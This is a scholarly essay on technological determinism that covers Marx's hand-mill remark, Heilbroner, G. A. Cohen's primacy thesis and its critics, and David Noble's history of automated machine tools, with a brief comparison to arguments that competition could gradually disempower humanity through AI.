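# Technological determinism in Marxism and in arguments that AI will disempower humanity

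## What technological determinism claims

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely on its own course and strongly shapes the society that uses it. *Marx and the Machine* (MacKenzie, 1984) separates this view into two claims. The first is that machines make history, meaning that technical change is the most important cause of social change. The second is that technical change is autonomous, meaning that social conditions do not cause it. A full determinist accepts both claims, but a person can hold either without the other. A historian who thinks that the cotton mill remade family life, but that merchants' money and demand for cheap labor produced the mill, accepts the first claim and rejects the second. Someone who thinks that inventions follow one another by a technical logic of their own, but that law and religion do most to shape how people live, accepts only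 the second.

Each part also comes in degrees. On the hard version, as Peter Stillman describes it in an essay on Marx, a particular set of tools and skills directly causes one particular set of political, legal and ideological arrangements. On softer versions, technology determines the outcome only in the long run, and many other factors intervene. The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a soft version in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), arguing that a society's technology determines what skills its workers need and how much supervision they require, but leaves a good deal else open. He thought nobody could say whether a computer society would have capitalists or commissars, but that it would certainly have technicians and bureaucrats. He also softened the autonomy part, noting that manufacture from interchangeable parts began in France and then, independently, in England, but caught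 on in neither country for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in America, where the government backed it, labor was expensive and there was no guild tradition to hinder it.

### Marx's vocabulary

Much of the argument about determinism concerns a few sentences by Karl Marx, and understanding them requires two terms. *Productive forces* are what people use to produce things: tools, machines and materials, and also human skill and knowledge. *Relations of production* are relations of effective power over the productive forces and over working people, roughly the ownership structure of an economy. For example, a feudal lord controls land and can claim the labor of the serfs on it, while a factory owner controls machines and hires people who have none of their own.

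Marx argued in the 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* that people enter into relations of production "appropriate to a given stage" in the development of their productive forces. Together, those relations form the economic structure of society, which supports a "superstructure" of law and politics. The productive forces grow until the relations that once helped them grow become "fetters" that hold them back, and an era of social revolution begins. But Marx added that no social order perishes before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for, and no better one replaces it until the material conditions for the new one have matured inside the old.

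Twelve years earlier, Marx had made the same claim in *The Poverty of Philosophy*, a polemic against the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon. He wrote that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and that the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits this remark with starting the modern debate, and Heilbroner's essay with reviving it among historians of technology. Shaw (1979), in *The Handmill Gives You the Feudal Lord*, takes the mill to stand for a general level of technology and labor skill. On this reading, Marx was not claiming that the hand-mill itself brought about serfdom.

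### Arrival, form and effect

The sentence about mills could mean that steam milling was bound to arrive, that it was bound to take the form it did, or that once it arrived it was bound to give rise to capitalists. These claims need different evidence, but writers on both sides often treat them as one. Milling is a convenient case for testing them.

Heilbroner makes the fullest case that technologies arrive in a set order. He held that the steam-mill follows the hand-mill because there is only one main path of technical progress. As evidence, he argued that inventors working separately often reach the same device at about the same time, that technology rarely leaps ahead (nobody was trying to get power out of the atom in 1700), and that scientists can usually forecast in general terms what will be possible in a few decades. He attributed these patterns to limits on what people know and what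 they can make. Hero of Alexandria described a steam engine in antiquity, but a useful engine needs large iron cylinders cast fairly precisely, and Boulton and Watt still had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder in the eighteenth century.

Heilbroner called this argument plausible but not proven, and he knew of no empirical studies to base it on. It is also an argument about order. It explains why steam milling could not have come much sooner, but it does not show that steam milling had to come. Heilbroner acknowledged that classical China had great technical skill and largely neglected to apply it to production, and he limited his claim to societies interested in developing productive technology. The claim that a technology will arrive is fairly strong for those societies but has little support otherwise.

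The claim about form does worse. Medieval people could grind grain by hand or carry it to a central water mill. Feudal lords tried to suppress the hand-mills, according to work by the historian Marc Bloch that MacKenzie cites, because a central mill gave them a better way to extract dues. Perhaps water would have won anyway, since it saved a great deal of labor. But the lords would hardly have needed to suppress hand-mills that everyone was eager to abandon, so their power had at least some part in deciding which kind of mill a village used. (It also makes the hand-mill an odd emblem for feudalism, and MacKenzie calls the aphorism historically inaccurate.)

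Heilbroner's own evidence also supports this view. To show that invention is not haphazard, he quoted the writer S. C. Gilfillan, who had counted 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. Such clusters suggest that inventors respond to a common need or a common stock of knowledge, but also that neither determines a single design. Heilbroner granted this for workplace machinery, whose designers have to allow for workers' education and cost.

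Heilbroner asked whether industrial technology is the necessary and sufficient condition for capitalism. It is necessary but not sufficient, since the Soviet Union ran factories much like those of older capitalist countries and had no class of private owners. Heilbroner suggested that Marx would have been nearer the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial *manager*. The steam-mill seems to lead only to a workforce that gathers at one site, keeps the hours of the machinery and answers to supervisors.

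Whether a technology is necessary for its supposed effect depends on the case. Engineers used to credit the typewriter with bringing women into offices, but Gilfillan answered that Japan had women office workers and hardly any typewriters. Marx had a better example of technology being necessary, in this case for capitalism. As Shaw reports his argument, ancient Rome had laborers without property, accumulated wealth and a developed trade in commodities, but did not become capitalist because its productive forces were too weak. This single case is weak evidence, since Rome differed from early modern England in many other ways, but it fits the modest claim that an economic system needs some minimum of technology before it can become established.

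### Determinism and fatalism

All of these claims differ from fatalism, the belief that effort makes no difference. Marx thought the working class would make the revolution, and Shaw objects to readers who assume a determinist must think it would happen whatever workers did. A determinist holds that people's decisions have causes, and that someone who knows the causes can predict the general pattern of the decisions. But the outcome still depends on what people decide. For example, a miller might buy a steam engine because a rival has undercut his prices. His choice is easy to predict, but if every miller had refused to buy one, there would have been no steam milling, which a fatalist has to deny.

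The difference matters in practice because people who dislike an outcome can learn what they would have to change from an argument that identifies the causes of people's choices. Heilbroner thought technology looked like an independent force only in one period of history, when markets had begun to drive invention and public control of technology was still rudimentary. He expected the problem to last until that control became much stronger.

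People discussing AI can easily confuse determinism with fatalism. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) criticizes US senator Bernie Sanders for describing AI, in a 2025 video lecture, as a force that acts on society from outside. In the same lecture, Sanders proposed a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay, and higher taxes on the wealthy to fund national health care. So although his account may well be determinist about AI's arrival, it is plainly not fatalist about its effects.

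### Was Marx a determinist?

Readers have never agreed on how to interpret Marx's 1859 Preface, partly because of its wording. Sayer (1987) points out in *The Violence of Abstraction* that it doesn't define productive forces. Shaw, who argues that Marx was a determinist, counts human skill and knowledge among the productive forces, probably as the most important of them. He concedes that "technological determinism" is therefore a slight misnomer. MacKenzie thinks the problem is much more serious, because if conscious, skilled work is a productive force, then people make history at least as much as machines do. Following the critic Raymond Williams, MacKenzie also notes that "to determine" can mean to compel an outcome or to set the limits within which people act.

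In the same book as the hand-mill sentence, Marx claimed that from 1825 onwards almost all new inventions resulted from collisions between workers and employers, who were determined to make the workers' special skills less valuable. He wrote that "after each new strike of any importance, there appeared a new machine." MacKenzie finds a longer version of this argument in *Capital*, where employers first take over hand production as they find it and reorganize the people doing it. They introduce machinery later, partly to break the hold that skilled workers still have over the work. On this account, social conflict causes technical change, so technology does not develop autonomously.

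Shaw replies that relations of production can speed up or slow down technical progress and still owe their existence to the level the productive forces had already reached. He adds that in Marx's general statements, the productive forces always determine the relations and never the reverse. His answer to whether the productive forces have a course of their own is "a firm yes and no." He says that every improvement happens in some social setting and that some societies have stagnated, but that Marx thought humans naturally tend to expand their powers.

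The answer preserves the part of the doctrine that gives technology power over society, at least over long periods, but mostly gives up the claim that particular machines develop independently of society. The two passages in *The Poverty of Philosophy* are then consistent, because the hand-mill sentence concerns the effect of a general level of technology, while the remark about strikes concerns when particular machines appear and what employers want them for. Sayer would reject even this compromise. He argues that Marx never meant "forces" and "relations" as names for separate things. The minute division of labor in early workshops was a productive force that later held back machine industry. If one arrangement can be both a force and a relation, it makes little sense to ask which determines the other.

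### A term of reproach

Historians and sociologists of technology came to use "technological determinism" mainly as an accusation. In 1979 Shaw wrote that Marxists agreed on little except condemning it as a vulgar form of Marxism. The view is still common outside universities. According to Technology and Society, scholars mostly hold that society shapes technology, while virtually every influential American who talks about AI describes it as at some level out of control.

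Calling a claim about a technology's arrival, form or effect "technological determinism" does not show that it is false. But few people will defend a position under a label that their colleagues use as an insult, and a critic who has only the label can easily end up refuting the hardest version, which hardly anyone holds. Heilbroner had already noticed that the extreme claims are easy to disprove but that the problem keeps coming back.

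### Cohen, Noble and AI

The philosopher G. A. Cohen openly defended determinism. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), he argued that the productive forces tend to grow in power throughout history, and that economic structures exist because they promote that growth. Sean Sayers, a critic of the book, describes Cohen's theory as Marxism in the form of technological determinism.

The historian David Noble studied how American manufacturers automated metal-cutting tools. He argued that more than one form of automation was available, and that conflict between owners and workers determined which one manufacturers adopted.

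Some researchers now argue that competition will push companies and governments to replace people with AI until humans have lost their influence over the economy and the state, without any sudden takeover. A reader of Noble may see this as the old error of treating a course that particular people chose as one that technology imposed. But competition might also be the explanation earlier determinists lacked for why people who are free to choose among technologies would keep making the same choice. Which reading is right depends on how competition selects technologies and how much choice it leaves people.

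## Cohen's case that productive forces explain social relations

G. A. Cohen grew up in a communist Jewish family in Montreal and went to Oxford in 1961, where he trained in analytic philosophy, which emphasizes exact definitions and explicit argument. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978, expanded in 2000), he applied that training to the theory he had grown up with. According to Wolff's memoir *Gerald Allan Cohen* (2011), critics such as the political philosopher John Plamenatz had doubted that anyone could treat the theory this way.

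Cohen reduced the theory to two main claims. The *development thesis* is that the productive forces tend to develop throughout history. The *primacy thesis* is that their level of development explains which relations of production a society has, far more than the relations explain the forces. Cohen treats the development thesis as more fundamental because his argument for the primacy thesis depends on it.

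### Ownership and work

The productive forces can explain the relations of production only if the two are separate things, so Cohen defined both carefully. The relations were harder to define. Plamenatz had pointed out that people describe economic relations in legal terms. For instance, a wage worker, unlike a slave, has the right to sell his labor. But Marx counted law as part of the superstructure, which the economy should explain, and the economy cannot very well explain law if it consists of legal rights.

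Cohen's solution, as Wolff describes it, was to define the relations by powers instead of rights. If squatters occupy a warehouse and nobody can get them out, the owner still has a right to the building but has lost power over it. Only the power belongs to the economic structure. On this view, property law exists because it protects powers that people already have.

Cohen also separated ownership from *work relations*, which are the ways people fit together while they produce things. A mill owner might have ten weavers work alone at ten looms, or might divide the job so that some prepare the thread and others tend the machines. The work relations differ, but in both cases the owner controls the looms and the weavers have none. Cohen put only the ownership relations in the economic structure. (A foreman is an awkward case, since he coordinates the work and also enforces the owner's power over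 the people doing it.)

Sayers (1984), in *Marxism and the Dialectical Method*, objects that nobody can separate forces and relations so cleanly, because cooperation is itself a productive force. He borrows an example from Napoleon, who thought that two Mameluke horsemen were more than a match for three Frenchmen, but that 1,000 Frenchmen could beat 1,500 Mamelukes, because the French were better organized even though the Mamelukes were better riders. Cohen replies to this kind of case that the productive force is the *knowledge* of how to organize people, which resembles any other technical knowledge, and not the organization itself. This reply works well enough for cavalry drill, and it keeps ownership out of the productive forces, as the primacy thesis requires. However, it means that the thesis covers who owns a mill but not how the owner organizes the weavers.

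A deeper objection is to the contrast between "material" and "social" behind these definitions. Cohen counts tools and skills as material and ownership as social. Tomlinson, in *Review of G. A. Cohen, Karl Marx's Theory of History*, replies that for Marx the "material" was practical human activity, which is social from the start. Tomlinson may well be right about Marx, but a distinction can be useful even if Marx never drew it, and most of the argument that follows does not depend on whether the theory is Marx's.

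### From scarcity to growth

Cohen bases his argument for the development thesis on three facts that he thinks have been true of people in every society so far. They live with scarcity, so they can satisfy few of their wants without effort. They are intelligent enough to find ways of improving their situation. They are also at least somewhat rational, so people who know how to satisfy a compelling want "will be disposed to seize and employ the means". Suppose a farmer works out that a heavier plow will break up clay soil in half the time. Neighbors with the same soil have a reason to copy it, and once they have it, they have no reason to go back to the old one. If this happens often enough over generations, productive power accumulates.

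None of these premises mentions feudalism or capitalism, and Cohen needed to leave them out. If the forces grew only because capitalism makes firms invest, the relations of production would explain the growth of the forces, which is the reverse of the primacy thesis. The development thesis cannot both follow from the primacy thesis and be one of its premises, as Levine and Wright (1980) point out in *Rationality and Class Struggle*.

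Cohen recognized that his premises did not quite establish his conclusion. People may care about other things more than easing their work, and societies do not always do what it would be rational for their members to choose. So he added historical evidence that societies rarely replace their productive forces with worse ones and often replace them with better ones. The rarity of decline is weak evidence on its own. Cohen himself thought that people have a partly unreasoned attachment to the tools they inherit, which would prevent decline even if people were not acting rationally. But this attachment would also prevent improvement, so the frequency of improvement is better evidence.

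Cohen also claimed only that productive forces "tend" to develop, so he argued that exceptions, such as the fall in productive power in western Europe after the collapse of the Roman Empire, do not refute him. In principle he was right, since children tend to grow even though illness stunts some of them. But a doctor can say what normal growth looks like and which illnesses interfere with it, and it is much harder to say what normal development looks like in a society and what interferes with it.

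### From growth to ownership

Cohen needs several more steps to get from growing productive forces to a particular kind of ownership. Levine and Wright set out these steps more explicitly than he did.

Cohen first claims that each level of productive power is compatible with only some forms of ownership. Slavery, for example, could not be the general condition of workers in a society that runs on computers, because people with enough education to work the computers would revolt and win. This argument is slightly too simple, because skilled people do sometimes work under compulsion. Stalin's government made imprisoned engineers design aircraft. But those engineers were a small group in a much larger economy, and Cohen claims only that slavery could not be the general condition.

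Cohen pointed out that compatibility between productive forces and social relations does not show that the forces have priority. If advanced technology rules out slavery, then slavery also rules out advanced technology, and a slave society might never get computers. Cohen gives the forces priority because of the development thesis, which holds that they tend to grow. They eventually reach a level that the existing form of ownership cannot accommodate, and then either the forces shrink back or the ownership changes. Cohen has already argued that the forces rarely shrink, so he concludes that the ownership will change. He thinks it would be irrational for people to keep the old form, because they would lose progress against scarcity.

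If several forms of ownership would allow further growth, the level of the productive forces explains why the old form ended but not which one replaces it. Cohen therefore claims that the new form will be the one *best* for developing the forces from then on. Levine and Wright think he insists on this because the primacy thesis would be badly weakened without it. Cohen maintains the claim even for the class societies before capitalism, most of which did little to encourage new technology. He says they may still have been the best available for growth at the time.

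The result is a rough scheme of four stages, in which "surplus" means whatever a society produces beyond what the producers need to live on.

| Level of productive power | Economic structure |
|---|---|
| No surplus | Society without classes |
| Some surplus | Class societies before capitalism, such as slavery and serfdom |
| Moderately high surplus | Capitalism |
| Massive surplus | Society without classes, in which the producers control the surplus together |

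Without a surplus, nobody can live off other people's work, so there are no classes. When a small surplus appears, production can grow only if somebody sets part of it aside. Cohen thinks poor producers would not make this sacrifice voluntarily, so growth at this stage requires a class that takes the surplus from them. Capitalism needs a larger surplus, because capitalists have to invest in new equipment repeatedly. Moving from this larger surplus to abundance takes more sacrifice, which only market pressure can impose. Once there is abundance, workers no longer need anyone to make them save.

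It follows that a socialist revolution in a poor country will fail. Cohen wrote that premature attempts would "eventuate in a restoration of capitalist society". This was a fairly good prediction, since the communist governments of eastern Europe began to fall eleven years later. But the Soviet Union had industrialized very fast without capitalists or a competitive market, which should have been impossible if only the market can impose the necessary sacrifices. Levine and Wright complained in 1980 that Cohen never directly considered a society with a ruling class, no capitalists, and a strong drive to industrialize.

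The left-hand column of the table lists amounts of surplus, not machines. Cohen's theory predicts capitalism at a certain level of productive power, whichever inventions brought a society to that level. Tomlinson finds it remarkable that a book so dependent on technology contains no sustained analysis of the concept. This omission weakens the argument less than it seems to, because the argument depends only on the combined power of the productive forces. But it means that the theory cannot settle disputes about particular machines. Cohen could accept David Noble's view that class conflict decided which machine tools American factories used, as long as the rejected design would have left the country about as productive.

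### Explaining a thing by what it would do

Cohen accepted that ownership affects technology. Capitalists invest in new machines because of the position capitalism puts them in, so the relations of production influence the productive forces. This makes it puzzling that the forces should explain the relations rather than the reverse.

He answers that the explanation is *functional*, meaning that it explains why something exists by the effect it tends to have. A society has a certain form of ownership because that form would promote the growth of its productive forces, given the level they have reached. Capitalism does cause growth, and its tendency to do so explains why it exists.

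Cohen explains capitalism by a *disposition*, a fact about what would happen if something else did. A wine glass, for example, is fragile before anyone drops it. Similarly, the tools and skills of a feudal society might be such that they would develop quickly if capitalists owned them, and this could be true before there were any capitalists. Cohen's explanation therefore does not rely on industrial growth itself, which came after capitalism and so could not have caused it.

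In symbols, where E is the thing to explain and F is its effect, the explanation has the form

(E → F) → E

The arrow in the brackets means that E would bring about F. The second arrow means that E comes about because of this disposition. The disposition comes first, then E, then F, so every cause comes before its effect.

The peppered moth is a biological example. In the nineteenth century, soot from English factories blackened the trees on which these moths rest. After that, dark wings would hide a moth from birds, even though most of the moths were still pale. The few dark ones survived more often and had more offspring, and within some decades most moths near the industrial towns were dark. They had dark wings because dark wings would hide them. This explanation does not require a later event to cause an earlier one, because it was already true that dark wings would hide a moth before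 most moths had them.

Levine and Wright take a social example from the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski, who studied the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea. Some kinds of fishing there were dangerous, and Malinowski argued that the islanders performed magic rituals because the rituals calmed them enough to go out. Even before any rituals existed, it was true that a ritual would calm them. If that fact is why the rituals arose or lasted, the explanation is functional. It is less clear than in the moth example how the fact could have led anyone to perform a ritual.

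Cohen explains the arrival of capitalism and its persistence in the same way. Capitalist ownership lasts for as long as it is the best available form of ownership for productive growth.

The socialist magazine Left Voice calls this theory fatalist, but Cohen writes in a footnote to his book that if the future is inevitable, that is "because of what men, being rational, are bound to do" (quoted in Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen*, 2022). Jacobin's article adds that people are not always rational, but that this is no more of a problem for Marx than for the supply and demand curves in an economics textbook. According to Wolff, Cohen accepted that class struggle was the immediate driving power of history but denied that it was the underlying one.

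The comparison with supply and demand is only partly right. When the price of bread rises, shoppers can each decide on their own to buy less, but no serf could end serfdom alone, however rational he was.

### Interests and capacities

Levine, a philosopher, and Wright, a sociologist, admired Cohen's book and thought it probably interpreted Marx correctly. They mainly objected that Cohen explains what classes have an interest in doing but says too little about whether they can do it.

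They start with the premise about scarcity and ask whose scarcity it is. Feudal lords competed for territory, so they needed revenue, soldiers and weapons, which gave them a reason to encourage better farming and better ways of fighting. Technology improved so slowly that most peasants would probably have been better off with no improvements and no lords. Peasants were not obviously short of leisure either, since at times in the Middle Ages the calendar had nearly as many holy days as working days. So the pressure to improve production came largely from needs that the feudal system had created, and much less from a universal wish to overcome scarcity.

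This is a serious problem for Cohen, because his premises must not depend on any particular form of ownership. He could answer that peasants surely wanted better plows too. But that supports only a weak universal push towards growth, whose speed and direction would still depend heavily on who was in charge.

Levine and Wright then discuss *class capacities*, their term for the organizational, ideological and material resources a class can use in a struggle. Their example is classical China as Marxists have traditionally described it. The state was highly centralized, the ruling class absorbed successful merchants, and the peasants lived in scattered villages that could not easily act together. If this description is right, many people could have gained from a different system, but no class could create one. The Chinese economy could have stayed as it was indefinitely, and Levine and Wright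 think it changed only when Western capitalism broke the ruling class's power from outside.

Cohen's book contains two possible replies. One is that a class that can make production thrive will attract allies, because people throughout society have a stake in production. The other is that economic crises make workers more militant, and a bad enough crisis makes the dangers of revolution seem tolerable by comparison.

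The argument about allies fits the rise of capitalism quite well. Merchants and manufacturers built up wealth inside feudal society, so they had something to offer other people before they had power. Levine and Wright suspect that Cohen modeled all the other transitions on this one. They point out that even in this case, the merchants' opportunity came partly from peculiarities of European feudalism, such as its fragmented political authority and independent towns.

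The argument is harder to apply to workers under capitalism. Workers are divided by occupation, race and nationality, and parliamentary politics tends to make socialist parties reformist. Growth in the productive forces can also reduce the capacity of the class that is meant to change the relations of production. In 1980, Levine and Wright already thought that better telecommunications and transport were allowing companies to spread production across the world and play one country's workers off against another's.

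Cohen had no good reason to expect crises to get worse. The usual Marxist argument that they would relied on the labor theory of value, which says that the labor needed to produce a thing determines its value, and Cohen had himself argued against that theory. Even people who have lost faith in capitalism may not know what to replace it with or how to organize.

Workers may also decide that the benefits of socialism are not worth the fight, which could bring death or years of poverty. And since everyone would enjoy the benefits, a rational worker would do best to let others take the risks. Levine and Wright do not think this makes revolutions impossible, because people also join them out of anger, solidarity or commitment to a cause. But they see no way to predict from a society's level of technology whether its people will have these motives.

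They concede that the productive forces make some difference. Revolutions often follow lost wars, because a defeated state is less able to repress its people, and states sometimes lose wars because their economies have fallen behind. This is probably the most promising explanation they discuss of how productive forces lead to political change. But it depends on rivalry between states, and very little on people's wish to escape from toil.

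Levine and Wright find it hard to fault Cohen's claim that each level of productive power allows only certain forms of ownership. Their objection undermines his inference that a form of ownership will disappear because it holds back growth. If they are right, technology limits which forms of ownership are possible, and the organized strength of different classes does much to determine which one a society ends up with.

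### Structures that block growth

In a 1982 review of the book, Joshua Cohen, another philosopher, made a similar objection to the development thesis itself. He argued that even if everyone is intelligent, rational and short of things they need, the structure of their society may prevent them from increasing production. According to Wolff, Joshua Cohen also pointed to long periods in which the productive forces declined, most notably after the fall of Rome.

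Tenant farmers in a hypothetical village rent their land by the year. Draining the fields would double the harvest, but any tenant who drained a field would pay a higher rent the next spring. The landlord could pay for the drains, but he can raise his income more cheaply by demanding extra days of work. The fields therefore stay undrained, even though everyone is rational and would like more grain.

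Cohen and the philosopher Will Kymlicka published a detailed rebuttal in 1988. They had to defend the claim that the productive forces' tendency to grow is *autonomous*. Joshua Cohen's later essay *Minimalist Historical Materialism* explains that, on this view, social relations, religion and politics neither produce the tendency nor permanently block it. If a social arrangement encourages growth, it exists because it does so. If growth requires a new arrangement, or even a new way for people to think of themselves, one can be expected to emerge.

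In the village, this means that the leases themselves can change. A bigger harvest would leave more for the landlord and the tenants to divide, so both always have a reason to agree on longer leases, but this does not guarantee that they will. In some villages they would, while in others the landlord might worry that richer tenants would be harder to control, or the tenants might not believe his promise to keep the rent down.

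Still, a permanent reason is likely to have some effect over a long enough period. If thousands of villages have a reason to drain their fields, and it persists for centuries, some will probably manage it, and they will be reluctant to let the drains silt up again. This makes the development thesis believable for humanity as a whole over thousands of years. The same reasoning gives much less support to the claim that any particular society will develop within a century or two. That weakens the primacy thesis, because a society whose ownership structure blocks growth might keep that structure for a very long time.

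### What counts as a fetter

Another philosopher, Richard Miller, asked what it means for relations of production to "fetter" the productive forces. The relations might stop the forces from growing, or only make them grow more slowly than some other system would. Cohen agreed that he had been unclear and wrote a long clarification, which he later added to the expanded edition of the book.

Cohen needed a definition of fettering that made it plausible both that every class society eventually fetters the productive forces and that people then overthrow it. Complete stagnation would be a good reason for revolution, but there is little reason to expect every class society to stagnate completely. Cohen therefore chose the comparative definition, under which relations fetter the forces if output could grow faster under a different system. Fettering is much more common by this definition, but people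 are unlikely to risk their lives for an untried system just because output might grow slightly faster under it.

Miller also distinguished between developing productive power and using it well, which matters for Cohen's account of modern capitalism. Cohen thought that capitalism would keep producing new technology, but that firms competing for profit would nearly always use it to make more goods, even when people would be better off with shorter working hours. So a capitalist economy could keep growing for as long as it lasted and still be a fetter, because it wasted the chance to free people from toil. Levine and Wright note that this shifts the question from whether the productive forces grow to whether people use them rationally.

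Cohen later suggested that the relevant measure of output might be the standard of living. Joshua Cohen finds this too vague to explain much, because it leaves unclear whether a person with more pay and longer hours has a higher standard of living, or whether a society does better by raising its average or by helping its poorest members. One could say that a society is on the highest path if nobody in it could gain without someone else losing, but very different societies could meet that condition, so it would not explain why one exists instead of another. One could instead add up everyone's benefits and look for the highest total. That would be little comfort to the people who lost out, and Joshua Cohen doubts that societies prevail historically because they have the highest total.

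Cohen also came to think that Marxists had failed to understand religion and nationalism because they had neglected people's need to identify with a group smaller than humanity. He narrowed his theory to a "restricted" historical materialism, which explains non-economic matters such as religion and politics only where they affect the economy. This version is easier to defend, but Joshua Cohen points out that it may leave out a lot. If slaves win their freedom and productive growth continues as before, the central claim about growth does not explain why they won it.

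Wolff reports that while Cohen was writing the book, he was sure Marx's theory of history was correct. Afterwards, he did not exactly think it was false, but he no longer knew how to tell whether it was true. His argument with Jon Elster also centered on that problem.

### Does a functional explanation need a mechanism?

Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, belonged with Cohen to a small group of scholars who began meeting in 1979 to discuss Marxism by the standards of modern philosophy and economics. He thought Marxists were far too quick to explain things by their benefits. For instance, hostility between workers of different races may benefit employers, because divided workers find it harder to strike. But this doesn't show that the hostility exists *because* it benefits employers. It might have other causes, and the benefit might be a coincidence.

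To rule out luck, Elster required a feedback loop. On his definition, a practice exists because it benefits a group only if five conditions hold. The practice must produce the benefit, and the benefit must be a real one for the group. The people who carry on the practice must not intend the benefit, and the group must not recognize where it comes from. Finally, the benefit must help to keep the practice going, through a chain of causes that passes through the group. Natural selection provides such a loop for plants and animals, but Elster did not think anything equally general does so for societies. Without a loop, he argued, the idea that economic structures rise and fall as they help or hinder production makes history look as if it had a goal, or as if someone were steering it. In *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), he urged Marxists instead to study how people's choices depend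 on one another.

Cohen replied that we can know a functional explanation is true before we know how it works. Naturalists before Darwin did not know about natural selection, but they had good reason to think that animals have their organs because of what those organs do. They could see how closely the organs of different animals matched their ways of life. Similar evidence is possible for societies. Malinowski reported that the Trobrianders used a great deal of magic when they fished in the open sea and none in the safe inner lagoon. The rituals appeared only where they would be useful. That is some evidence for his explanation that the rituals existed because they were useful, even if we do not know how their usefulness brought them about.

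Cohen also described four ways in which a functional explanation might work:

- It is *purposive* when someone sees that an arrangement would have a certain effect and sets it up for that reason. A landowner might fence off common land because he expects it to pay.
- It is *Darwinian* when arrangements vary for unrelated reasons and the ones with useful effects survive, as may happen when firms compete.
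- It is *Lamarckian*, after the naturalist who thought that animals pass on what they acquire through use, when something adapts during its own lifetime and hands on the result. The members of a workshop might gradually adjust their habits without any plan, and then teach the new habits to apprentices.
- It is *self-deceptive* when people do something because of its effect but hide this from themselves. A ruling class might adopt a doctrine because it suits them, while sincerely believing that they adopted it because it is true.

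Part of the disagreement is only about words. Elster's conditions exclude effects that people intend, so he would not count the landowner's fence as a case for functional explanation, whereas Cohen would. The economist John Roemer, who belonged to the same group, describes the rest of the disagreement in his introduction to *Analytical Marxism* (1986). He writes that both men wanted to base historical change on the rational behavior of individuals, but disagreed about whether we have to understand how that behavior produces an event before we can claim to have explained it.

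Elster's demand for a mechanism is too strict as a rule for all explanations, but it is reasonable for Cohen's theory because there is so little other evidence. Doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain for decades before anyone knew how, and it would be odd to say that they could not explain why a patient's headache had gone. But their confidence came from a huge number of patients. Cohen's theory covers four kinds of economic structure and a handful of transitions between them, several of which happened in societies that influenced each other. These cases are too few to rule out coincidence, or some other factor that changed both the technology and the ownership.

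Levine and Wright take a position in between. They accept functional explanations as long as someone can make a plausible case that a mechanism exists, even if nobody understands it in detail. They reject Cohen's because they think class struggle, the obvious candidate, does not reliably work as the mechanism. Defenders of Cohen may benefit from looking for a mechanism. Schwartz (2022), in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, argues that Elster's idea of explanation by mechanisms supports functional explanations better than Cohen's idea of explanation by general laws.

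Two of Cohen's four possibilities, the purposive and the self-deceptive, require people with the power to change who owns what, so they run into the problem of class capacities again. A Lamarckian process could change ownership gradually, but the owners could often stop it once they saw where it was leading. The Darwinian possibility is more promising, because it does not require anyone to want productive growth or any class to organize for it. It does require several rivals, and a way for the less productive ones to disappear or copy the more productive ones. Competition between firms or states might provide both, although the historian Robert Brenner argues that property relations have to change before economic development can begin.

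## Noble's case that class conflict chose the form of automation

Cohen's theory explains who owns a society's factories, but not which machines they use. David Noble examined the choice of machines in his history of automatic machine tools after the Second World War, published first as an essay, *Social choice in machine design* (1979), and then as a book, *Forces of Production* (1984, reprinted in 2011). In both he argues that the winning design owed more to the power of the military and of factory managers than to its technical merits.

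### Machines as weapons

In *Capital*, Marx returned to his claim that new machines tended to follow strikes. He wrote that one could write quite a history of the inventions made since 1830 solely to give capital "weapons against the revolts of the working class." Noble used the line as an epigraph. But such a history would not show that employers had chosen machines that broke strikes over better ones.

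The economist Stephen Marglin extended the idea from machines to the organization of work in "What Do Bosses Do?" (1974). Adam Smith had explained the division of labor in a pin factory partly by the time workers saved by not switching tasks. Marglin answered that one person could save nearly as much time by cutting wire for a day or two, then sharpening points for a day or two, and so on. He thought employers gave each worker a single task so that no worker could make and sell a whole pin without an employer. The economic historian David Landes replied in "What Do Bosses Really Do?" (1986) that dividing the work did cut costs, partly because employers could hire lower-paid workers for the easy tasks. He also argued that factories needed powered machinery to beat production at home. A similar reply can be made to Noble, because an arrangement that gives employers more power may also be the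 cheapest.

Harry Braverman, a former metalworker, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers try to separate planning work from doing it. They find out what skilled workers know, move that knowledge into an office, and leave the shop floor with simpler tasks that lower-paid workers can do. Numerical control was one of his examples of this process, called *deskilling*. Noble added a detailed history of a rival technology that would have kept more of the planning on the shop floor.

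### Two ways to make a tape

Machine tools cut metal off a workpiece. A lathe spins the workpiece against a cutter, and a milling machine moves a spinning cutter across the workpiece. In an ordinary machine shop of the 1940s, a machinist read the blueprint, chose the order of the cuts, and worked the cranks and levers, judging progress by sight, sound and touch.

A factory that needs a million identical bolts can build a machine that makes nothing else, but many machine shops make small batches of different parts. They needed automatic machines that could switch quickly between parts. Wartime work on aiming guns had taught engineers to move heavy equipment precisely in response to electrical signals. If the signals came from a tape, a shop could change the part by changing the tape. The hard problem was getting the right movements onto the tape.

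*Record-playback* solved this problem by recording a machinist's work. The machinist made the first part in the usual way, or guided a stylus around a template if the part had complicated curves, while a recorder stored the machine's movements on magnetic tape. The machinist could stop the recorder while measuring the part, and erase a bad cut and record it again. When the tape played back, motors repeated these movements and the machine cut an identical part.

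With *numerical control*, a programmer worked from the blueprint, so nobody had to make a first part. The programmer calculated the path the cutter had to follow, broke it down into hundreds or thousands of small instructions, and punched these in a numerical code as patterns of holes in a paper tape. A control unit at the machine read the holes and sent signals to the motors. Programming was slow because the programmer had to foresee every movement, including how fast the cutter would turn and how quickly it would advance through the metal. Somebody still had to try out the tape on the machine to find the mistakes.

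Noble compares numerical control to the Jacquard loom of 1804, which wove patterns from punched cards prepared from a drawing on graph paper. He compares record-playback to the later player pianos, which reproduced a particular pianist's performance. A recording could include things a machinist did without thinking, such as small adjustments as the cutter wore down. Since every new part needed a new recording, the factory would keep needing machinists to make them. With numerical control, the programmer supplied this knowledge and could do so from an office.

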